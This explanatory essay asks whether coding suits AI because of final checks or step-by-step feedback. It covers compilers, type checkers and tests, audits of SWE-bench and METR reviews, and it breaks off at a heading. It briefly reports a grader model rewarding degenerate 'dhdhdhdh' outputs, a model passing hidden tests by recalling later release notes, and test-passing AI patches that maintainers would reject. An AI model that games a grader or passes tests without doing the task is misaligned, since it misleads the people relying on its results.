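# Feedback at every step or a check at the end: what makes software tasks tractable for AI

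## Final checks, intermediate checks and the dispute about coding

Large language models are AI systems that produce text one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. Developers have used them to build coding agents, which are programs that let a model edit files, run commands, look at the results and try again until a piece of software works. Coding is the office job in which such systems have advanced furthest. In an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that coding dominates what AI companies earn by selling other businesses access to their models. Patel found this odd because a general-purpose system ought to help with other desk work too. His own attempts to get models to rewrite transcripts, which are also just text, had disappointed him. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that code even looks like an unpromising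 place to start, because one misplaced character can make a whole program useless.

Most explanations of why software tasks are tractable for AI start from the fact that a computer can check software automatically. They differ on which checks matter, the final check of the finished program or the many small checks before it.

### One task, two kinds of check

In one puzzle on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, the program is given a list of squares, each with a position and a side length. It has to find the height at which a horizontal line leaves equal area above and below. If one square has side 2 and its bottom edge at height 30, and another has side 1 and its bottom edge at height 23, the total area is 5. The line must leave 2.5 below it, so the answer is 30.75.

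A first draft may well crash on this input. There is no square between heights 24 and 30, so a program that divides by the combined width of the squares at each height will divide by zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) prints such an error message, which reports a division by zero on line 73 and shows these two squares as the last input. For a programmer running a half-finished draft, this message is an intermediate check, meaning an automatic report on part of the work or on unfinished work. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, supplies other intermediate checks before the program runs. Later the programmer submits the program, and the site runs it on a set of test inputs and accepts or rejects it. This is a final check, meaning an automatic verdict on finished work, measured against the goal of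 the task. A task has end-to-end verifiability if a reliable and affordable final check exists for it.

Zhao ranks tasks on five levels by the quality of their feedback and puts program testing one level below compilation. Tests can prove a program wrong but not right, because a program can pass every test and still fail on the next input. A compiler can determine with certainty whether code follows the rules of the language, but a program that follows them all can still do the wrong thing, such as draw a line at the wrong height.

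Decomposability is the degree to which a task splits into parts that someone can do and check separately. In the puzzle, one function could compute the area below a given height and another could search for the right height. The first is easy to test alone. Zhao's example is a sorting function, which gives the same output in a web server as in a data pipeline if it shares no changing data with the surrounding code. Splitting a task does not by itself supply any checks, since a history book splits into chapters that no tool can test.

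### What "dense" feedback can mean

People who think the small checks make coding tractable for AI often say that code gives "dense" feedback. The word can mean that feedback comes often, that it gives credit for partial success, or that it shows what went wrong, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Frequency is how often feedback arrives during the work. According to *Generative Compilation* (2026), the usual practice is to let a model finish entire files, then run the compiler and return the errors to it. The paper instead proposes giving the model compiler feedback on partial code while it is still writing. The model gets feedback sooner, under the same language rules.

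Partial credit is a graded score for work that is partly right, and diagnostic content is information about where and why something failed. One line from an online judge, a service that runs submitted programs against tests, can include both. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives the example "Time Limit Exceeded at testcase 6 (Score: 25/100)". The 25 is partial credit. The rest is limited diagnostic content, which shows only that the program was too slow on the sixth test. The frequency of feedback can change while its format stays the same. In the same experiment, one setting allows a single revised submission and another allows up to eight. The division-by-zero message gives diagnostic content (a line number, a cause and an input) but no partial credit.

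More feedback does not always help. In *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026) had models rearrange C and C++ programs so that a compiler could speed them up. The compiler's remarks about what it had managed to optimise guided the models. Precise remarks raised the success rate 3.3-fold. Ambiguous remarks did harm and led models to change what the program computed.

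### Feedback as reward and feedback as observation

A check can affect an AI system as an observation or as a reward. An observation is feedback that a model reads while working. It changes what the model writes next but not its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A reward is a number that developers use in training to make a model's behaviour more or less likely.

Karpathy used a mathematics problem to explain to Patel how reinforcement learning uses rewards. The model makes, say, a hundred complete attempts, called rollouts. If three reach the answer in the back of the book, training makes every token in those three more likely. Karpathy called this procedure "sucking supervision through a straw". In its simplest form, a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this by subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's own. With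 a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.03, so each token of a successful rollout gets a push of +0.97 and each token of a failed one gets −0.03. In a successful rollout, a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same +0.97 as the step that solved the problem. If all hundred rollouts fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing.

The reward in this example is an outcome reward, which a system gets once, for the finished result. A process reward scores individual steps. Karpathy said process rewards had not taken over because comparing an answer with a key is trivial, while grading half a solution takes judgement. Developers often use another language model to do this grading, and he described a training run in which that model gave full marks to solutions that had degenerated into strings like "dhdhdhdh".

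Models mostly receive error messages as observations. Ordinary training on automatic verdicts uses only the score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes such training as unable to exploit execution errors at all. Hübotter and colleagues use the message in training. After an attempt, their method shows the model the error and recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that now look less likely, so the adjustment varies from token to token. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, a small model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. Some of that margin may not come from the error messages, because the method also beat the baseline, by 70.2% to 66.6%, on science questions and tool use. There, the only feedback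 was a score, and the method used successful attempts as hints for failed ones.

### The case for the final check

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known statement of the verifiability explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and Wei's "law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. A task suits training when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and competing solutions to the same problem are easy to rank. Wei argues that AI systems learn faster under these conditions because training can take many steps, each with a lot of signal. He adds that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a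 thorough set of tests in advance.

The last property on Wei's list, continuous reward, is partial credit. He therefore already allows for graded feedback, and an experiment in which partial credit helped training would not refute him. He concedes that most benchmarks lack it, since a solution to them is either correct or not, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. If the examples are separate problems, the average measures the model's performance, but two failed programs for the same problem still both score zero. A better illustration is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which he takes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking. Any two valid packings can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon.

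Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves hardly any unverifiable benchmarks to compare with.

Karpathy gave a shorter list in November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score any attempt. Karpathy says verifiability determines how far an AI can "practice" something. The squares puzzle easily meets all three conditions. In 2026 he contrasted people who judge AI by free chatbots with those who use it professionally for code and mathematics, and The Decoder's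 *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects the gap to his earlier argument that fields with clear right answers gain more than writing or consulting. However, progress in consulting would be hard to see even if it were happening. Neither Wei nor Karpathy requires any feedback before an attempt ends.

### The case for the small checks

The rival explanation is that coding is tractable because errors surface early and close to their cause. Zhao gives the clearest scholarly statement of this view, crediting the progress of code generation largely to "dense, local, verifiable feedback at every token". A type error points to a specific line and mismatch, whereas a pass-or-fail result doesn't show where or why the program failed.

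Much of Zhao's argument, however, concerns an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing programs. This gives a signal at every token for any kind of text, so code must differ in its strict rules and local structure. Zhao also has to explain how some models improved at code through reinforcement learning, and says that they began with that earlier training and then used compilers and test suites as verifiers. By the end, Zhao cares most about the division between tasks with and without verifiable feedback, which Wei could accept.

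Two essays by programmers argue from watching agents at work. Brooker (2026), in *What’s Easy Now?*, proposes a "feedback loop hypothesis": in the long run agents will find tasks easy where accurate feedback is available and hard where it is not. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes an agent as a flawed component inside a loop of building, testing and trying again, which puts his claim in the observation channel. Some of his examples are small checks, such as the "explicit and immediate feedback" that the programming language Rust gives about certain mistakes. His main prediction is about something else. He expects storage engines, the parts of databases that read and write data, to prove easier for agents than websites. A storage engine has a fairly simple specification that tools can test without a human, while only people can say whether a website is easy to use, and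 people are slow and inconsistent. That is an argument from end-to-end verifiability. (Wei, curiously, uses a website as an example of easy verification, because any layperson can quickly see whether Instagram works. He is counting human checks, and Brooker wants automatic ones.)

The second essay, *Programming Is Real Engineering, And AI Proves It*, appeared on the blog jerf.org in 2026 and is closer to a pure version of the rival view. It compares coding agents to children bowling with bumpers along the lane. Failed compiles, tests and integrations, along with error messages, keep knocking the agent back on course, and without them it "rolls into the gutter relatively quickly". The author says that other fields cannot build as many bumpers and that AI does worse there. The bumpers include whole-system tests as well as compile errors, so the essay is comparing having every kind of check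 with having hardly any. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted programming, also groups different checks together. It calls verifiability the decisive variable and counts a test suite, a reproducible crash and a compiler alike as instances of it.

Other explanations are abundant training data and the attention of AI developers, who had commercial reasons to put coding first. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) lists both alongside automated feedback.

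### Where the two explanations part

Ordinary programming has both intermediate and final checks, so AI's success at it fits either explanation. Tasks with only one kind of check can help distinguish between the explanations.

| | Many intermediate checks | Few intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable final check** | A programming puzzle with a thorough test suite | A competition mathematics problem with an answer key |
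| **No reliable, affordable final check** | A website that has to be easy to use | A new diet that is supposed to improve health |

The diet is Wei's example: anyone can propose one in a sentence, and finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

The verifiability explanation predicts that models will become strong at the mathematics problem, since training needs only the answer key. The rival explanation predicts that they will lag well behind their level in code, because a mistake in the second line of working isn't reported until the final answer comes out wrong. The predictions are reversed for the website. If early, local error reports matter, agents should do well, because compilers and automated tests of the buttons check nearly everything they write. If the final check matters, agents should produce sites that run and have working buttons, but stop improving at making those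 buttons easy to find.

A milder form of the rival view is harder to test. On this view, a final check is necessary, and intermediate checks speed up the work by reducing the number of attempts or the time spent on mistaken approaches. It predicts the same result as Wei's view for the website and differs from his on mathematics only in degree. Tasks with many intermediate checks also tend to be easy to split into smaller tasks, which further complicates the comparison because an agent might do well on them for that reason alone.

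## What compilers, type checkers, linters and tests each report

How much the small checks can explain about why software tasks are tractable for AI depends on which mistakes they catch. A program usually goes through a parser, a type checker, a linter, individual unit tests and then the full test suite, in that order. The first three examine the program's text without running it. Tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones.

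### Five defects in a median function

Suppose a shop wants a function, written in Python, that returns the median price of its orders. The shop's records show a cancelled order as a price of 0, and the request says to leave cancelled orders out. A hasty first draft might look like this:

```
1  def median_price(prices: list[float]) -> float:
2      count = len(prices)
3      ordered = sorted(prices
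4      middle = len(ordered) // 2
5      return str(ordered[middle])
```

The draft sorts the prices and returns the one in the middle. Line 3 lacks a closing bracket. Line 5 turns the answer into text, although line 1 declares it as a "float", Python's name for a number with a decimal point. Nothing uses the variable "count". When the number of prices is even, the median is the average of the two middle ones, but the draft returns only the upper one. The programmer also misread the request and kept the cancelled orders in.

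A **parser** works out the grammatical structure of a file's text, or stops with an error message that gives a line and a column. This takes a few thousandths of a second on a file this short. The message points to where the text stopped making sense, which may be after the mistake. An expression inside an open bracket can continue onto the next line, so older versions of Python pointed to line 4 in cases like this one, while recent versions report an unclosed bracket on line 3. Once the bracket is closed, the parser accepts the file, because the other four defects are all grammatical.

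Language models rarely make syntax errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six freely downloadable models write short programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type rules. On average, about 6% of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were syntax errors, and the other 94% were type errors.

**The type checker.** A type checker takes the parsed program and the declared types of its variables, functions and libraries, and checks that each value has a type the surrounding code accepts. The TypeScript and Rust compilers do this themselves, while Python leaves it to separate programs such as Pyright. The checker lists each mismatch with its file, line and column, and usually the expected and actual types. For the draft, it would report that line 5 returns text although line 1 declares that the function returns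 a number. Without that declaration it would report nothing, because the function would be allowed to return text. Checking one file takes about a second, and checking a very large code base can take minutes.

The cause of a type error is not always on the reported line. In one case from Mündler and colleagues, a program starts with an empty list and then adds a number to it. TypeScript infers that the list can never hold anything and reports an error at the addition, but the fix is to declare the list's type where the list first appears.

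These tools can also supply facts about a program that contains no errors. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, describes how agents could use language servers, the programs behind an editor's "go to definition" command, to find a name's definition and every place the code uses it. An agent needs these locations to rename a function. They go out of date quickly, because inserting a line at the top of a file shifts every line number below it. Zhang also proposes rewarding an agent when the number of reported errors falls, but only as a supplement to success at the whole task, which is sensible because deleting the faulty function would also remove its errors.

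A **linter** searches the text for patterns that are legal but suspicious, or that break a project's style rules. It reports the line and the name of the rule, usually within seconds. Here it would flag "count" on line 2 because the variable stores the length of a list but is never used. Some type checkers can give the same warning if the programmer turns it on. The unused variable does no harm, but the programmer may have meant to treat even lengths separately and then forgotten. The linter can't distinguish that mistake from a harmless leftover.

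A **unit test** runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, often in milliseconds. With the bracket repaired, the draft fails a test on the list 3, 1, 2 because it returns the text "2" instead of the median, the number 2. Once the programmer fixes that too, the test passes, and only a different input exposes the next defect. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the draft returns 3 instead of 2.5. The failure report gives both numbers but doesn't identify the faulty line, although Python does give a line when a program crashes.

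The **full test suite** contains all of a project's tests, including those that run several parts together. Running it can reveal that a change to one function has broken something in another file, which no test of the function alone would show. The failing test may be far from the line that caused the failure. A small library's suite may finish in seconds, while a large project's may take hours. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between short programs, which take little compute to test, and repairs to whole code repositories, which take a lot.

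The table below shows which tools catch each defect, assuming the programmer has already fixed the defects in the rows above it. The first row is "yes" throughout because every tool has to parse the file.

| Defect | Parser | Type checker | Linter | Unit test on 3, 1, 2 | Suite that adds 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text returned as a number | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
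| Unused variable | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong result for even lengths | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cancelled orders included | No | No | No | No | No |

No tool catches the last defect unless someone writes a test for the shop's actual rule. A test with the list 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 and an expected answer of 20 would catch it, because the draft returns 10. However, if the programmer who misread the request also writes the tests, the expected answer will be 10 and the draft will pass. The draft also crashes on an empty list. Whether that counts as a sixth defect depends on what the shop wants to happen when there are no orders, which the request doesn't specify.

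### Blocking type errors while a model writes

If most compile errors are type errors, one could try to prevent them altogether, which would also show how many wrong programs are wrong because of type errors. Mündler and colleagues did this by checking types while the code was being written.

Each time the model picks a token, their method checks whether the program so far, including that token, could still be completed without type errors. If it couldn't, the method rejects the token and the model picks again. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it checks complete programs, and a half-written program is nearly always invalid. The team therefore built a checker for partial programs that covers a large part of TypeScript.

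In one example, the model has just written "parseInt(num". The function parseInt turns text into a whole number, but "num" is already a number. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B continued with a comma and a second argument, which is grammatical but breaks the type rules. The method searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds toString, and allows that continuation while blocking the comma. It rarely blocks the model's first choice, which was acceptable 99.4% of the time even with the smallest model tested.

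The models wrote solutions to two standard sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The constraint cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have cut that number by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% on average. For example, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

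The paper's counts explain the difference. Qwen wrote 636 programs for HumanEval, four for each of 159 exercises. Without the type constraint, about 130 failed, but only 17 of those failed to compile. The rest compiled but did the wrong thing, so even a perfect type constraint could have fixed at most 17.

With the constraint, 21 more of Qwen's programs compiled across both sets of exercises, and 15 of them passed their tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, 99 more programs compiled and only about 15 more passed. Removing type errors helped mainly when the model already had a workable solution. Unsurprisingly, the constraint gave its largest gain, 37% on average, in a separate task where models had to repair programs that did not compile.

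Even the 3.5% depends on applying the checker selectively. The checker did not cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues applied it only to programs that had already failed to compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program. The share of correct programs fell in 22 of 24 combinations of model, exercise set and sampling setting, and did not differ significantly in the other two. In one combination, Qwen solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the checker and 72.3% with it.

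The checker rejected some valid code because it did not allow a program to use a function before defining it, which TypeScript permits. In one exercise, a model began to write a call to "isPalindrome", a function it would normally have defined further down. The model had already written "is" when the checker blocked the name, so it completed the name as "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real compiler accepted, the checker would have rejected 982.

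Biagiola and colleagues used a checker with no such gaps for TOML, a much simpler language. The checker raised the share of correct results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. An early check can therefore help, especially with a weak model, but a check that blocks correct work can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

### How far the final check can be trusted

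Most of Qwen's failures on HumanEval showed up only when tests ran. Judging whether software works therefore depends mostly on tests. The best-studied final check made of tests is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. To pass, the patch must make a set of failing tests succeed without breaking another set that already succeeded. The model never sees either set.

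OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description omitted. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three.

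The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, which is still above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. The audit was less likely to find tests that are too lenient, because those would mostly be among the problems the model solved.

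OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Many of the flaws were familiar, such as over-strict tests and missing requirements, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers chose this as the most common issue in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

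Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least some of the broken ones. The tests may have been too lenient, or the models may have guessed luckily or relied on memory. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, which the hidden tests required but the task description did not.

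METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has studied the opposite problem, in which tests accept work that people would reject. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project as it stood. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is thin evidence about test-passing work. Of those four, none came with adequate tests of its own, three had missing or inadequate documentation, and three had linting, formatting or typing problems. Linters and type checkers, which run earlier and take less effort to run, could have reported problems of that last kind. The final tests missed them, just as they miss the unused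 variable in the median function.

A larger study supports the finding. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their judgement is noisy too. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, which the tests are meant to detect.

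METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human developers, could not respond to a reviewer. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also looked for valid patches that the tests had rejected, and found one in only 1 of 27 problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails a flawed test can also be wrong.

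Software's final check is thus a collection of tests, most of which a programmer could also run along the way. The test on 1, 2, 3, 10 is an intermediate check when the programmer tries it on a half-finished function, and part of the final check when the shop runs it on delivery. The same test covers a different share of the work each time, and on delivery its result decides whether the shop accepts the program. Type checkers are a partial exception because their results don't depend on a choice of inputs, but they check a program only against the rules of the language. To determine whether the shop's function is acceptable, a check has to include the rule about cancelled orders, and someone has to read the request correctly to put it there.

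## When a check at every step saves work

A faulty safe is an extreme example of how much work small checks can save. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a lock with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who knows nothing about the combination has to set all ten dials, try the door, and start again if it stays shut. There are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, so finding the right one takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the person can solve it one dial at a time. Each dial takes about 50 tries on average, so the whole safe takes about 500.

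Opening a lock with K dials of N settings each takes about N^K/2 tries without clicks and K × N/2 with them. If each dial has 100 settings, an eleventh dial would multiply the number of tries by 100 without clicks, but add only 50 with them.

Simon, an economist who had co-written some of the earliest AI programs, wanted to explain how people prove theorems or play chess when there are far too many possible sequences of moves to search. He argued that they notice signs of progress and drop approaches that show none. In a footnote, he warned that the saving may be overstated in the safe example, because it treats all combinations as equally likely. Programmers and language models never search that blindly. Most strings of characters aren't programs, and even a poor first draft is far better than random text.

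Besides hearing the click, the person at the safe benefits because each dial stays in place while the others turn. Simon's story of two watchmakers isolates this second benefit. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts that hold together, so he loses only a few minutes' work to an interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. (That compares only the work lost to interruptions. Including the time Hora spends on assemblies that nobody interrupts lowers the ratio to about two thousand.) Neither watchmaker checks his work, so Hora's advantage comes entirely from keeping finished subassemblies.

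### What makes a click useful

The clicks help so much because the dials are independent. Suppose instead that the dials work in pairs, and a pair clicks only when both dials are right. Each pair has 10,000 settings, so the five pairs take about 25,000 tries, which is fifty times as many as 500 but still far fewer than 10^20. If all ten dials depend on one another, the only click comes when the door opens, which is too late to guide the search.

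The clicks also have to be accurate, though not perfectly so. Suppose every dial also clicks at one wrong setting. The person can turn each dial through all 100 settings, which takes 1,000 tries, and write down the two that click. That leaves 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to try on the door, which opens after about half of them on average, so the search takes roughly 1,500 tries. Unlike before, the person needs the door to find out which clicks were true.

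Finally, a click has to mean that the safe is closer to opening. If the clicks come from worn spots on the dials that have nothing to do with the combination, finding all ten doesn't help open the safe. Similarly, a programmer who has misunderstood the whole request can fix every compiler error without getting any closer to what the customer wanted.

Guessing a password from its hash is a task with a reliable final check but no feedback on partial progress. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the input. Many websites store only the hash of a password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what the person typed and compares the two. An attacker who steals a hash can check guesses in the same way, with practically no chance of error. A random password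 of ten letters and digits has 62^10, or about 8 × 10^17, possibilities. A guess with nine characters right produces a hash that looks no closer to the stolen one than a guess with none right, so the attacker should expect to need about 4 × 10^17 guesses. If the site confirmed each correct character separately, the attacker should expect to need only about 310.

Guessing the input to a hash meets every condition on Wei's list except the graded score. The example is therefore consistent with his full list, but it refutes the shorter version of his law, that an AI system can learn to do anything a computer can check.

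### When nobody can tell whether half a solution is right

Hash functions are designed to be hard to invert, but more ordinary problems can be hard in the same way. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. If the items weigh 14, 23, 31, 38, 45 and 52 and the target is 99, checking an answer only requires adding up its weights. A total close to the target doesn't mean the selection is nearly right. The pair 52 and 45 adds up to 97 but shares only one item with the sole solution, 23, 31 and 45. With six items, anyone can try every selection. For long lists, nobody has found a method that is always fast, because the problem is NP-hard.

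The paper is about a kind of intermediate check that the researchers call a process verifier, which reads an unfinished text and determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the requirement. The TypeScript checker that Mündler and colleagues built is a process verifier for one requirement, the absence of type errors. A process verifier for the knapsack problem would be extremely useful but extremely hard to build, because the check can be as hard as the task itself. To decide whether the 23 can go in the bag, it would have to work out whether some of the other items weigh exactly 76 together, which is another knapsack problem.

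Even a perfect process verifier may not help. In another construction by Botta and colleagues, a generator writes strings of D digits, each a zero or a one, and the task is to get it to produce a string with an even number of ones. The generator always picks a last digit that makes the number odd, unless the digits before it match a secret sequence. Trying a wrong sequence rules out only that sequence, so a search needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the generator on average. For 21 digits, that is about a million calls. The paper proves this for a search without a process verifier, but adding one would make no difference. Every unfinished string could in principle be completed with an even number of ones, so the verifier would approve them all.

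### Fifty steps by a competent model

A model that writes code gets most steps right without any checks, so a 50-step task where each step succeeds with probability p is a better example than the safe. Assume that one wrong step ruins the result, that the model doesn't notice its own mistakes, and that a second try at a step is as likely to succeed as the first.

With only a final check, the model has to write all 50 steps before it learns anything. The whole attempt is right with probability p^50, so it takes 1/p^50 attempts on average. Each attempt costs 50 steps:

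expected steps with a final check only = 50 / p^50

With a perfect check after every step, the model repeats a step until it is right and then moves on. Each step takes 1/p tries on average:

expected steps with a check at every step = 50 / p

It is also possible to check after every tenth step and to redo only those ten if something is wrong. This costs 50/p^10 steps.

| Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 50 are right | Steps needed, final check only | Steps needed, check every 10 steps | Steps needed, check every step |
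|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 3.5 million | 466 | 62.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | about 650 | 84 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 61% | about 83 | 55 | 51 |

Botta and colleagues prove a special case of these formulas, with p = 1/2 and D in place of 50. Their generator flips a coin for each digit, and the task is to write D zeros. This takes D × 2^D calls on average with a final check and 2D with a perfect process verifier. For 50 digits, that is about 5.6 × 10^16 calls and 100 calls.

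For a weak model, the task is feasible only with intermediate checks. At p = 0.80, relying on a final check alone takes 56,000 times as much work as checking every step. At p = 0.99, it takes about 1.6 times as much, and a developer might accept that to avoid building the other checks. So intermediate checks could have been essential to early coding systems but only a convenience for later ones doing the same tasks.

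Developers give better models longer tasks, though. If p stays at 0.99 and the task grows to 500 steps, a single check at the end takes about 76,000 steps on average, against 505 with a check at every step. The ratio is 1/p^(K−1) for a task of K steps, so doubling the length of the task roughly cancels the benefit of halving the error rate per step.

Most of the saving comes from the first few checks. At p = 0.80, a check after every ten steps cuts the work from 3.5 million steps to 466. Checking after every step adds 45 more checks but saves only about 400 more steps. By this measure, a programmer who runs the tests only after finishing each function gives up little.

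Checks also take time. At p = 0.95, checking every step means about 53 checks and saves about 600 steps, so it is worthwhile if a check takes less time than about eleven steps. (This leaves out the time for the final checks.) At p = 0.99, 51 checks save 32 steps, so a check has to take less than about two thirds of the time of a step. A parser is easily fast enough, but a full test suite that runs for an hour is not.

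Real models do better than the formulas assume in some cases and worse in others. A model that corrects its own mistake three steps later has in effect a higher p and needs the checks less. But a model that has misread "leave out cancelled orders" will probably misread it again. Its chance of getting that step right hardly improves with repetition, so a bare rejection at step 12 doesn't help much more than one at the end. A diagnostic message about what was wrong could help here, because it can change the next try. The formulas leave this out because they assume that a check only accepts or rejects.

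### Checks that miss some errors

The compilers and linters in the previous section are nothing like perfect. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step. Of all the steps that the model writes, a fraction p are right and pass. Another (1−p)(1−c) are wrong and pass anyway. A step that has passed is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1−p)(1−c))

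At p = 0.95 and c = 0.5, this is 0.95/0.975, or 97.4%. Over 50 steps, that small increase from 95% raises the chance of a correct result from 8% to 27%. The last column of the table gives the expected number of steps if the model also has a reliable final check and starts again whenever a result fails that check.

| Share of errors caught | A step that passes is right | All 50 steps are right | Steps until the final check passes |
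|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 8% | 650 |
| 0.13 | 95.6% | 11% | 472 |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 27% | 188 |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 77% | 68 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 53 |

A check that catches only half of the errors saves about three quarters as much work as a perfect one. This is the best argument for sloppy intermediate checks in software, which don't need to establish that the work is right as long as a final check does. Without a final check, nearly a quarter of the finished programs are wrong at c = 0.9, even though they passed all 50 checks.

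The row for 0.13 is a rough guess at what compilation alone might do. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 13% of Qwen's faulty programs failed to compile. These were whole programs, not single steps, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that for a strong model the compiler is a much weaker check than "feedback at every step" implies, and that most of the benefit would have to come from running tests along the way.

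The formula also assumes that the check misses errors at random, equally often at every step, but real tools consistently miss particular kinds of error. A type checker catches almost every mismatch between text and numbers but never catches a wrong formula that returns the right type. If a task depends mainly on getting formulas right, c is close to 0 for that task, however well the tool does on others.

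A check can also wrongly reject good steps. If it does so at random, the model tries again and wastes little work. But the checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested rejected the same valid constructions every time, so retrying could not get them accepted.

Even a process verifier that never makes a mistake can cause a subtler problem. Botta and colleagues show that rejecting tokens one at a time changes which answers a model gives. In a three-digit version of their example, the generator picks each digit by coin flip, and the string must contain at least one 0. Seven strings qualify, and a final check that rejects 111 leaves them equally likely. A process verifier approves everything until the generator has written 11 and then forces a 0, so 110 comes up a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. The verifier checks only whether a good continuation exists, not how likely the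 model is to find one, so it can let the model reach a point where the only permitted continuation is one it would hardly ever choose.

Erasing more than the last token can help. Botta and colleagues had a CodeLlama model write test cases for Python functions, while a trained verifier estimated the chance that the text so far could still be completed. When the verifier rejected the text, the model could erase its last few tokens. This produced more accurate and more varied test cases than the simpler methods they tried, with less computation.

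### What a learner can recover from the outcome

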